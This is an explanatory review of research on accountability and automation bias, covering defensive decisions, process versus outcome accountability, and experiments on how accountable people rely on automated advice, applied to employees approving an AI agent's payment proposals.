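Leaving things unchanged can also be easy to defend. *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The study varied the drug's risks, its benefits and whether it was already on sale. Participants were more accepting of drugs with lower risks and greater benefits, and they tolerated risk least when they felt accountable for the decision and the drug was not already on sale.

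Accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else when a drug was not on sale and posed a moderate or high risk, even though it would have saved many more people than it killed. They also thought about the problem in a more integratively complex way, so an approver could write a long, balanced note and still cause a delay that does more harm than good.

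Tetlock and Boettger attribute the result to a combination of loss aversion and blame avoidance, since people expect those harmed by a change to blame whoever allowed it. For example, patients who suffer side effects from a new drug can blame the decision to put it on sale, while patients who die because it is unavailable may never learn that it could have saved them.

Tetlock and Mellers cite this experiment as evidence that accountability makes people averse to risk. This is too broad, because participants were more willing to tolerate risk when the drug was already on sale. They seem to have been avoiding responsibility for a change, and in other settings keeping things as they are can be the riskier choice.

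With the supplier's invoice, either decision could count as a change. Approving replaces an account number that has worked for years, so an employee who focuses on the supplier's record might refuse. But the department pays this supplier every month, so an employee who focuses on the payment might see holding it back as the change. Either mistake could lead to a complaint, from the company if the money goes to a fraudster or from the supplier if it arrives late. If the employee approves 98 of every 100 proposals, refusing may feel like the decision that needs justifying.

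### What people report about their own decisions

None of these experiments shows how often people at work knowingly choose an option they think is worse. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They define a defensive decision as one in which a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but deliberately chooses another for self-protection. The managers considered their ten most important decisions of the past year and reported how many had a defensive component.

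On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten decisions were defensive. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent reported five or more. Many gave examples. One had kept a senior manager on the team to avoid a conflict, despite being fairly confident that this would harm the service, and reported that parts of the service had since stalled for 16 months. Another had thought an external applicant was better qualified but appointed an internal one because of pressure from superiors. Avoiding conflict, mainly with colleagues and subordinates, accounted for 35 per cent of the examples, and pressure from superiors for 19 per cent.

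Defensive decisions are not always cautious. Artinger and colleagues describe investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they considered overvalued because everyone else was buying them. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar herding among mutual fund managers, who reason that their employers can't fire all of them. An approver whose colleagues all accept the agent's proposals could likewise feel safe approving them.

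Artinger and colleagues think their figures are conservative, because managers would be reluctant to admit to such decisions and superiors with something to hide may not have forwarded the invitation. But the wording of the question may have raised the figures. It began by telling managers that decisions in organisations are frequently defensive, which makes it easier to admit to one. A decision with "a defensive component" also need not be one in which the manager chose the worse option, and nobody checked whether the rejected options would have turned out better.

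Managers reported making fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to failures by looking for the cause rather than someone to blame. The correlation was -0.31, so differences in how teams handled failure would account for about a tenth of the variation in reported defensive decisions. The managers described both their teams and their own decisions, and someone unhappy at work might describe both more harshly. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an experiment to establish the cause.

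A later study by one of them, Artinger (2025), provides some of that evidence. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, 315 managers responded to workplace scenarios. They made more defensive choices when the workplace lacked both psychological safety (the shared belief that a team will not punish people for admitting mistakes) and authentic leadership (leaders who are open and act on the values they profess). Either one was enough to offset the lack of the other. The workplaces were imagined, though, and the experiment varied how safe managers would feel, not whether they had to justify a decision.

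Surveys and experiments detect different kinds of defensiveness. A survey can show that people knowingly chose what they thought was the worse option, which Simonson's and Wilks's experiments cannot. But auditors who bend the evidence without noticing would truthfully tell a survey that they had made no defensive decisions. Only an experiment that compares accountable people with people who aren't could detect the change in their judgment.

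### Whether a defensible choice is a failure

Conforming to the audience's view can improve a decision if the audience knows more. A security officer who has seen dozens of hacked mailboxes may be right to want every change of bank details blocked until someone has phoned the supplier. A new employee who adopts this view will probably catch more fraud. Tetlock and Mellers see a similar trade-off for intelligence analysts. Analysts who depend on politicians' approval may tell them what they want to hear, but those who answer only to one another may ignore what policymakers legitimately need.

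Copying the officer is a problem because a company usually wants an approver as an additional check. Suppose the employee would catch 80 of 100 fraudulent payments using their own judgement, and the officer would catch 90. By copying the officer, the employee would also catch 90. But if the officer reviews the payments too, and the two decide separately and make unrelated mistakes, together they would catch 98. If the employee copies the officer, the pair catches only 90. However, two people who decide separately and can each block a payment will also block more legitimate payments between them.

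Choosing the option that is easiest to justify can also be reasonable. Tetlock (2000), in *Cognitive Biases and Organizational Correctives*, argues that psychologists call a choice an error because they assume that people are trying to be good scientists or to get the most value for themselves. But people in organisations also have to keep working with those they answer to. He writes that when a problem is unfamiliar or complex, it may often be sensible to focus on the options that are easiest to justify, even if irrelevant alternatives then affect the choice.

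He adds that how people make a decision can matter regardless of its result. Employees who feel a decision treated them unfairly are more likely to protest, cheat or resign. A supplier may accept a late payment more readily if the company can explain that it rings every supplier whose bank details change. A decision made for a stated and widely accepted reason is also easier for someone else to check, and a colleague can apply the same reason to the next invoice.

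Managers disagree about what counts as an error. Tetlock asked managers to evaluate scenarios describing decisions that researchers often criticise, as well as various ways of holding people accountable. Conservative managers who disliked ambiguity were the most likely to defend quick, confident judgements and to distrust complicated accountability arrangements. Tetlock and Boettger also caution that a choice in the drug experiment that looks irrational under one ethical view can look reasonable under another. For example, someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a reason to keep a risky drug off the market.

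These arguments are strongest where there is no right answer, as with Simonson's beers, or where people disagree about which harms matter most. They are weaker for the bank details, because either the supplier or a fraudster wrote the email, and a widely accepted reason does not change who wrote it. They are weakest for the managers in Artinger and colleagues' survey, who said they thought another option was better for the organisation. A company can make the conflict less common by making the useful step the easiest one to defend. If everyone in the accounts department accepts that a changed account number should be checked by phone, an employee who only wants to avoid criticism will ring the supplier.

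### Finding the audience's default

Before making approvers answerable, a company can check past complaints to find out which decision their audience treats as the default, meaning the one nobody has to explain. If the department head has questioned dozens of late payments but never an approval, approving is the default, and employees who answer to her will probably make more wrong approvals. If the security officer questions only approvals, refusing is the default, and wrong refusals are more likely. When the audience is an auditor whose views are supposed to be unknown, the company can ask employees separately which decision they would expect to explain. If nearly all give the same answer, they believe they know what the auditor wants.

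The company can then test whether the default affects decisions. It can randomly assign employees to answer to the department head, the security officer or nobody, and give them all the same mix of sound and harmful proposals. If the department head's group approves more of both kinds and the officer's group refuses more of both, accountability has only changed how readily they approve proposals.

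## Being judged on reasoning or on results

The person an employee answers to can judge how the employee decided (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). These can reward different behaviour, because careless decisions sometimes end well and careful ones badly. When fraud is rare, for example, an employee can approve payments for months without reading them and lose no money.

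### How little a month of results reveals

Suppose two employees each decide on 100 proposals a month, and one proposal in 500 is harmful. One employee approves everything unread, while the other phones about ten suppliers a month to check and stops four in five of the harmful proposals. The careless employee would have no losses in 82 per cent of months, and the careful one in 96 per cent. In 79 per cent of months neither would have a loss, so a manager who looked only at losses couldn't tell which employee was careful.

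If the manager starts out thinking an employee is equally likely to be careful or careless, one month without a loss should raise the probability that the employee is careful from 50 to only 54 per cent, and a year without one should raise it to 87 per cent. Losses can mislead the manager too. If half the staff are careful, 18 per cent of those who suffer a loss in a given month will be careful people who were unlucky. But an auditor who looks at ten changes of bank details can see at once who rang the suppliers.

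The phone calls take time and delay payments, and they prevent a loss only about once every six months. If the company judges its staff on each month's losses and late payments, the careless employee will usually look slightly better than the careful one. Under a process standard, the calls always count in the careful employee's favour. But employees have little reason to drop a useless step, or to try a better one that the auditor doesn't look for.

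### Comparisons in the laboratory

Early experiments favoured process accountability. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge other people's attitudes and state how likely their judgments were to be right. According to Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, participants who had to justify how they judged gave more accurate probabilities than those who had to answer for their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability gives people a reason to do well but no guidance on how, and compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

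Sluga has two reservations about this result. The outcome-accountable participants competed for prizes that went to the five most accurate, which may have encouraged them to gamble on extreme answers. The researchers also excluded a comparatively large number of them for failing a check on whether the instructions had worked, so the rest may not have been typical.

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) studied how people learn from experience. Participants played marketing managers who used features such as colour and shape to predict the popularity of phones for elderly people, and then saw the correct answer. Some expected to be judged only on their accuracy. Others expected to see one of the phones again, explain how to work out its popularity, and be judged only on the quality of their argument.

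Participants judged on their reasoning predicted a phone's popularity better than those judged on results when each feature added a fixed amount to it, so that they could find a rule and apply it. What they were judged on made no difference when the relationship was more complicated and remembering similar phones worked better. Having to justify the process might therefore help an approver more with checking bank details, which involves following a rule, than with sensing that an email is "not how this supplier writes", which involves comparing it with remembered examples.

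The advantage has proved hard to reproduce. Sluga repeated the phone task with the original instructions and participants from the same university pool. Those accountable for their process were again more accurate on average, but the difference was about half the original size and could have been due to chance. It was even smaller in a version where two of the four features were irrelevant. Sluga also reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to reproduce the result. The same team could not reproduce Simonson and Staw's older finding that process accountability makes people less likely to keep investing in a failing project.

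Most of these studies compared process accountability with outcome accountability, so they can't show whether having to justify one's reasoning is better than having to justify nothing. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) made that comparison in two experiments, with 144 and 110 people. Participants estimated how poisonous cartoon bugs were, from 0 to 50 milligrams per litre, using the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. They judged 250 bugs during training and saw the correct answer each time. One group also had to justify 20 of these judgements, chosen at random, well enough for someone else to reproduce them. They knew this in advance but not which judgements would be chosen, much like an employee whose company audits a random 8 per cent of approvals.

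In the first experiment, a bug's toxicity depended on how its features interacted, which favours remembering similar bugs over applying rules. Hoffmann and colleagues expected justification to push people towards rules and make them less accurate. In the second, toxicity was a weighted sum of the features, so they expected justification to help. Justification did not reduce accuracy in the first experiment or improve it in the second. When participants in the second experiment later judged new bugs, the typical error was 6.2 for those who had justified their judgements and 5.8 for those who had not. The results were about 11 times more likely if justification made no difference than if it improved accuracy. Justification also did not change whether people relied on rules or on memory.

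Justification made participants slightly less confident (by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment), but only about the judgements they had just justified. Those who wrote better justifications were not reliably more accurate, so a company that plans to assess employees by their written reasons may misjudge how accurate they are.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have seemed helpful in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people's judgements worse. But their own experiments tested accountability only weakly. Everyone earned money for accuracy, so both groups were answerable for results to some extent. People who justified their judgements could also win a voucher, and their odds were better if a reader could reproduce their estimate. Clearly describing a bad judgement would have improved those odds as much as clearly describing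 a good one.

Sluga also tested 42 loan officers at one commercial bank. They chose which of two fictional companies was the better candidate for a loan while an eye-tracker recorded what they looked at. Half were told to decide as if they had to defend each choice to the credit committee, and expected the researcher to ask for their reasoning. The others were told that nobody would evaluate their decisions. There was weak evidence that the accountable officers looked at more of the information, but the sample was too small to be sure. Most officers in both groups looked at nearly everything, so they had much less room to improve than an accounts employee who approves proposals unread.

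### Ten months of forecasting

A laboratory session is too short for people to learn much from their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 people through a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update them until the outcome was known. All of them first took a 90-minute forecasting course, which taught them, for example, to ask how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged by one of three standards.

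Outcome-accountable forecasters were judged only on accuracy. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly score for how they worked, and the researchers assured them that bad luck would not lower it. Half of the score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as making more forecasts per question and reading news stories. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated written explanations without seeing the accompanying probabilities. A hybrid standard weighted accuracy and process equally.

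Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125. The table shows the scores of each group's averaged forecasts and how often other forecasters changed their forecasts after reading an explanation from that group.

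| Standard | Brier score (lower is better) | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, but its advantage over process accountability was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. For individual forecasters the gap was even smaller, at about 0.018 points, and it was not significant on a second measure of accuracy. Individuals under the two standards were about equally accurate on questions asked early in the season, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, so a single session would probably not have shown the difference.

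Chang and colleagues think that people judged on results are freer to experiment and drop what doesn't work, while people judged on process stay close to the approved method. They did not test this explanation directly. In every group, forecasters who reported using the approved method more were also more accurate, yet the process group had the most reason to use it and still finished last. Feedback may be part of the explanation, because forecasters judged on results received a score about three times a month and those judged on process only once.

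Process accountability did make people better at explaining themselves. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading their explanations, and 85 per cent of all such changes improved accuracy, whichever group the explanation came from. Similarly, an employee who must explain how they check bank details may be more useful to a new colleague than one who only has a good record.

The tournament is weaker evidence on whether accountability is better than none. Forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a comparable group accountable for outcomes, a gap of about half a standard deviation. But Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the unaccountable group. Those forecasters also received no training or feedback. The lack of feedback may have mattered a great deal, but the lack of training probably mattered little,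 because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did as well as trained ones.

Sluga also found an advantage for outcome accountability when people had to adapt. Participants chose between options using information about which clues had been reliable and feedback on their own choices. Those judged on results were slightly more accurate, whether the better strategy was to rely on the single best clue or to weigh them all. Those judged on reasoning did not search more thoroughly, although theories of process accountability usually assume that they would. Sluga concludes that the differences across all his experiments are small, vary by task, and favour outcome accountability about as often as process accountability. He suspects that published research overstates the benefits of process accountability because studies that found no difference were less likely to be published.

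### When a justified check finds nothing

A company may announce a process standard but unintentionally apply an outcome standard. Auditing firms, for example, want their staff to show professional scepticism, which means questioning a client's figures and following up anything odd. Most follow-ups find an innocent explanation. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) found that evaluators reward staff whose appropriate scepticism uncovers a misstatement (an error in the client's accounts), but penalise staff who were just as appropriately sceptical and found nothing. This bias from knowing the result is called the outcome effect.

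The finding has held up better than many in this field. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019) reproduced the effect and tried to reduce it, but failed to do so. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its own managers can easily disregard results.

The effect gives employees a reason to stop checking. The careful employee who rings ten suppliers a month makes about 60 calls for every fraud they stop. If the department head rates each call by what it turned up, she will tell the employee about 60 times that they held up a payment for nothing, and once that they did well. A colleague who never rings anyone will hear nothing until a fraud gets through, which happens about once every five months. The head may believe that she wants careful checking, but the employee will learn from her reactions that she wants checks that find fraud, and nobody can know beforehand which ones will.

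Occasionally rewarding auditors for fruitless checks can make them less sceptical in later work. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer studied such rewards in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* They call the behaviour costly scepticism, which Shipman (2021), in *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors*, reports they define as scepticism that was appropriate given what the auditor knew, but that added costs and found no misstatement. In three experiments, auditors treated a reward for it as an unexpectedly good result. They then became more cautious about their own position and avoided the risk of another fruitless check. They responded less to warning signs in later tasks and were less willing to tell their managers about serious ones.

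When a supervisor consistently rewarded costly scepticism, auditors became less averse to risk and more sceptical. An employee who gets a single bonus for a phone call that found nothing may therefore think they were lucky and hesitate to call again, but if every justified call earns a bonus, they learn that calling is safe. A company can also have someone rate the decision before anyone knows how it turned out. This person would see the email, the agent's reasons and the employee's notes, but not whether the supplier confirmed the change.

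### Box-ticking and bad luck

A process standard can become box-ticking. Chang and colleagues point out that following standard practice is safe for the person being judged, who can say after a failure that they did everything expected of them. If the auditor checks only that the employee rang the supplier, an employee in a hurry could ring the number in the email's signature, speak to the fraudster, and tick the box. Fraudsters might also begin asking companies to update a supplier's phone number a month before asking them to change its bank details. The employee would then follow the procedure and still reach the fraudster. Sluga notes that when a process standard prescribes a method that doesn't suit the task, people judged on results do better.

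A looser standard, under which employees must explain how they concluded that the request was genuine, is harder to meet without thinking. But it also requires the auditor to interpret more, so the result can influence the rating more. If the company can specify the procedure exactly, it may not need to hold anyone accountable for following it, because the payment software could require a call to a number that has been on file for at least a year.

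Judging employees on results can punish bad luck and reward good luck, as it would for the two employees who each decide on 100 proposals a month. Judging results over a year reduces this problem, but an employee with a bad habit then learns of it late. An outcome standard also has to count wrong refusals, so someone has to find out afterwards whether the refused proposals were sound.

Outcome accountability suits work where results arrive quickly and often, luck evens out, and the best method is unknown or keeps changing. For example, an employee who approves an agent's weekly stock orders for a chain of shops learns within days which shops ran out and which threw food away, and can adjust before the next order. Process accountability suits work where harm is rare or slow to appear and people already know a check that usually reveals it, as with the supplier's bank details. It is also useful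 where colleagues have to understand and repeat what the employee did.

A company can use both standards, judging each employee on whether they made the right checks and using a year of losses and wrongly refused payments across the whole department to decide which checks are right. Chang and colleagues give some reason to expect this to work, since their hybrid forecasters were nearly as accurate as the outcome group and nearly as persuasive as the process group. But each of those forecasters was judged by both standards, and they learned the result of every question. An accounts department with one harmful proposal in 500 would have far fewer failures to learn from.

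## Experiments with accountable users of automated advice

An employee who decides on an agent's proposals starts with an answer that is usually right. Psychologists call it automation bias when people let an automated aid replace their own checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss problems the aid didn't flag, such as an invoice the department has already paid. It also leads to errors of commission, in which people follow the aid when it is wrong, for example by approving a proposed payment to the fraudster without ringing the supplier. Researchers have been testing since the 1990s whether accountability reduces these errors.

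### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that shows how large the problem can be. Skitka, who had worked with Tetlock on the 1989 experiment, did not vary accountability in this one. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when the needle on a gauge entered a red zone. Half of the students had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended which button to press.

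Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students with the monitor that it could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without a monitor. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one.

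The students estimated that the monitor announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Believing that the monitor made mistakes was therefore not enough to make them look for the mistakes.

Even so, the monitor helped overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka reports the first and last rows, and the middle two are calculated from her error counts and totals.

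| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which its instruction was wrong | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

A student who ignored the monitor would have avoided every error of omission and commission but got about five fewer events right. Accountable people who make fewer automation errors may therefore be using the aid more carefully, or they may have stopped using it. To tell which, a researcher also has to measure how people respond when the aid is right. For an approver, the first row corresponds to the agent's sound proposals and the third to its harmful ones. If each wrong instruction cost £48,000, the monitor's gain of 11 correct responses in the first row would not make up for its losses elsewhere.

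Skitka also investigated whether people follow a computer's wrong instructions because they don't look at the gauges or because they look and trust the computer more. In three further studies, she described situations in an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power station, and put the computer's recommendation next to the gauge readings. Participants showed no general preference for the computer. When the computer and the gauges indicated different actions in the aeroplane, participants followed whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

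So accountability only has to make people look, which is fairly simple. Responsibility may also matter. Students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But this figure comes from only 39 students, who answered the question after their flights, so some may have been explaining behaviour they had already noticed in themselves.

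### Students, pilots and the feeling of being accountable

One research group ran two experiments in parallel, one with students and one with commercial pilots. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that in both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check that it was correct and made fewer automation errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports much the same about participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance.

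These results are based on how accountable people felt, not on whether the researchers had made them accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later tested the effect of making students accountable. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Wilkins (2019), in a master's thesis that reviews this research, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, adds that accountability also improved performance. The students therefore probably had not just started to ignore the aid. The 1996 results suggest that they did better because they checked it more often.

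Wilkins has a reservation about the earlier studies because the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed with the participants. People tend to comply when someone in authority is watching, so the students might have checked less if they had only expected questions later. Accounts employees, by contrast, usually work without an auditor in the room.

However, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in the simulator. Pilots who said they had internalised a sense of accountability double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, from a comparison the researchers made only afterwards. The researchers could not control which pilots felt accountable, and those who did may have been more conscientious to begin with. Some may also have described themselves as accountable because they noticed they were checking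 a lot.

The same thing could happen in an accounts department with 40 employees. Suppose the department tells 20 of them, chosen at random, that they will be audited, and each half includes ten conscientious people who feel answerable whether or not they expect an audit. If only the conscientious people ring suppliers, the two halves will catch the same number of frauds, although the 20 people who feel answerable will catch far more than the 20 who don't. A manager who compared employees only by how answerable they felt would wrongly conclude that the audits work.

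One possible reason accountability helped students but not pilots is that airline pilots, unlike the students, already answer to an employer and a regulator, so a researcher's request may add little. The loan officers in Sluga's experiment may have been in the pilots' position, since they looked at nearly all the information whether or not they were accountable. An employee who approves invoices unread, and whom nobody has ever questioned, has more in common with the students. The experiment with pilots may also have been too small to detect a slight benefit.

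When the pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to remember seeing signals that would normally have appeared but had not. An employee could make the same mistake and sincerely tell an auditor that the agent's screen had shown a match with the supplier's old bank details when it had not.

### Two small experiments with other aids

Few other researchers followed this up. Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people who use automation, and his search missed the study of pilots.

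In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students performed a simulated combat identification task, in which a mistake could mean firing on their own side. They had advice from an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. Accountability seems to have improved their use of the aid, since it mattered most where there were more mistakes to catch. But if the researchers divided the students equally, each of the four groups had only 13 members. An aid that is wrong 40 per cent of the time also gives people frequent reminders to check it.

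Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is present. Forty people managed resources with an automated agent in a simulation. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, appears to describe the same experiment. As the title indicates, the accountable players shared more with the agent.

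The players' own scores and the agent's scores also changed significantly, but their combined score did not. Accountability made people more cooperative without clearly making the pair more successful. An approver who became more cooperative with an agent might approve more of its proposals. The comparison also favoured finding a benefit from accountability, because players who thought nobody was collecting data had less reason to try.

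Wilkins measured accountability by asking players how prepared they were to justify their decisions, and the accountable players did not rate themselves significantly higher. He wrote the question himself because he could find no existing measure. It may have been a poor one, since someone who expects an interview can easily feel unprepared for it. By contrast, in the study of pilots, those who felt more accountable performed better, but the attempt to create that feeling had no detectable effect.

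### Telling people that they are responsible

A company that wants more careful approvers might start by reminding them that the decision is theirs. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a similar reminder in personnel selection in *Check the box!*. European data protection law restricts purely automated decisions about people, and the researchers wanted to find out how to get the person in charge to actively review an AI system's recommendations instead of just accepting them.

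Participants selected job applicants using a dashboard that summarised the applicants' data and an automated system's recommendations. Before they began, one group read general information about the system, another read that it could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who read about errors checked the recommendations more intensively and rated their own decisions as better. Those who read about their responsibility did neither, which surprised the researchers.

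Participants in this experiment had no reason to expect questions from anyone, so it doesn't show that an audit would fail. It does suggest that a line on the approval screen reading "You are responsible for this payment" is a weak substitute for an audit. A line reading "The agent cannot tell whether the supplier still controls its mailbox" might work better, because the employee would also know what to check. Skitka had tried something similar in another simulator study, in which some students learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. She called the results preliminary but encouraging.

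Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is another correlation, and people who are good at selecting staff may also like to read the details. But it fits Skitka's conclusion that the errors come from not checking. In both the personnel selection task and the simulator, participants had access to information that could expose a bad recommendation.

### Losing money for wrong answers

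Accountability usually includes some expectation of reward or punishment. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the effect of this expectation without an audience or any need to give reasons. They asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented by paid writers. Each worker judged 24 reviews. For each review, workers gave their own answer, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change theirs.

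Workers earned a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer on a third of the reviews. On another third, they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer. On the rest, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Some workers saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the words that had influenced it or an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Haduong and Smith used two measures to separate good reliance from bad: how often people who began with a wrong answer switched after correct advice, and how often people who began with a right answer kept it after wrong advice. A person has to tell good advice from bad to do well on both, because always following the AI gives a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second, while always ignoring it does the reverse.

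Under the threat of losing money, people took 40 per cent longer over their first answer and 10 per cent longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. When the advice was wrong and came without an explanation, they kept about 6 per cent fewer of their right answers. With ChatGPT's explanations, they corrected slightly fewer wrong answers and kept slightly fewer right ones. With highlighted words, they corrected more wrong answers and kept no fewer right ones. These differences were small, and the threat did not reliably predict how many answers people corrected or kept. Haduong and Smith concluded that pressure brought no consistent benefit.

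Part of the reason may be that the workers could find out little by working harder. People can spot invented hotel reviews only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, and the workers had no way to check whether a reviewer had ever stayed at the hotel. ChatGPT's explanations could not help much either, because it could have written one for the opposite answer. The employee in the accounts department has a similar problem with the agent's reasons until they check by phone.

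Time pressure did more harm, significantly reducing accuracy. People finished in about 20 seconds, although they had 30 and normally used about that many. Haduong and Smith think that the workers became anxious and relied more on the AI. One worker reported going along with it when the timer was running. Relying more on the AI explains why people gave up right answers, but it should also have led them to correct more wrong ones. Workers who saw explanations corrected fewer, so they had become worse at telling good advice from bad as well as more willing to accept it.

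A company may tell employees who approve invoices that wrong approvals will count against them, while also measuring how many invoices they clear in an hour. The warning may encourage them to take longer on each invoice, but the hourly target leaves them less time to do so.

Haduong and Smith also describe a survey of business managers by Gazit, Arazy and Hertz (2023), in which the pressure of responsibility overrode the managers' logical reasoning and made their reliance on AI less appropriate. But the managers only reported how they would behave.

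### More reliance, less reliance and better reliance

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who had to justify a decision relied more, not less, on an algorithm. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, details of the house and the prices of similar ones. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others needed it for a business loan application, where somebody else would review the figure and they would expect more pressure to justify it. They all gave a first estimate, received another from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then settled on a final figure.

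When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, those filling in the loan application relied more on the algorithm than those deciding whether to sell did. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people who expect a review want to look objective, and an algorithm seems more objective than an estate agent. In a further experiment on the loan application, they told some participants to aim for objectivity and others for accuracy. Those aiming for objectivity had a stronger preference for the algorithm over the estate agent.

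Other participants also learned that the adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This made people deciding whether to sell rely more on the adviser, whether it was the estate agent or the algorithm. It also made people applying for a loan rely more on the estate agent, but it increased their reliance on the algorithm less. The researchers had predicted this. They argue that accountable people examine information more critically, and that a rate below 100 per cent draws attention to the algorithm's errors, which people tend to forgive less readily than a human's.

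An accuracy figure on the approval screen might therefore affect accountable employees differently from other employees. But selling a house and applying for a loan differ in more than accountability. A loan applicant may want a high valuation, for example, while a seller needs to know what buyers will pay. The experiment also didn't directly vary whether anyone would question the participants.

Aghazadeh and colleagues measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's:

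weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first values a house at £300,000, receives advice of £340,000 and settles on £330,000. They have moved £30,000 of the £40,000 between their first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.75. Following the advice reduces their error from £35,000 to £5,000 if the house is worth £335,000, but increases it from £5,000 to £25,000 if the house is worth £305,000. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, so it measures how much people rely on advice but not whether they should.

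*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes a trial, still running, in which participants forecast product demand, most of them with help from an AI tool. Some learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others that an outside analytics team is. The researchers will record both the weight of advice and how far each forecast is from true demand. If people who are responsible for the tool's errors rely on it less but forecast no better, accountability will only have made them more reluctant to use it.

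About 400 people are due to take part in that experiment and another 400 in a second. The second will test separately three things that companies often introduce together: who takes the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the tool's output. The registered end date is December 2027.

People are also more inclined to adopt an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes, according to Busuioc and Alon-Barkat in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* They had already shown this in a survey experiment in the Netherlands, and they designed a follow-up in which some participants, chosen at random, would be made accountable before they decided. If accountability works as they hope, participants should stop treating advice differently according to whom it concerns, even if they follow just as much of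 it overall. In the accounts department, an employee might accept the agent's warnings about foreign suppliers but dismiss the same warnings about local ones. An audit that only counted accepted warnings would miss this.

### How closely these tasks resemble approving an action

The wrong instructions in Skitka's simulator are the closest match in this research to an agent's harmful proposal. A system recommended a specific action, and the person decided whether to press the button, with other evidence available that the recommendation was wrong. But her students could check that evidence by glancing at another part of the screen, while the employee approving a payment has to find a phone number, reach the supplier and possibly hold up the payment until someone answers. People may need stronger accountability to make that call than to glance at a screen.

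Faults were also far more common in the simulator, where twelve occurred in about 67 minutes of flying, or one every five or six minutes. Where only one proposal in 500 is harmful, an employee would have to keep checking for months without finding anything harmful. The experiments were too short to show whether accountability can sustain such checking, and Wilkins lists the duration of its effects as unknown.

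Participants in the hotel and house experiments also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. But an employee approving an agent's action usually sees the email, the agent's reasons and the proposed payment together. A company could copy the experiments by showing employees the email and asking what they would do before revealing the proposal. That would take longer, and Tetlock's work on commitment suggests that accountable employees might then defend their first answer even when the agent was right.

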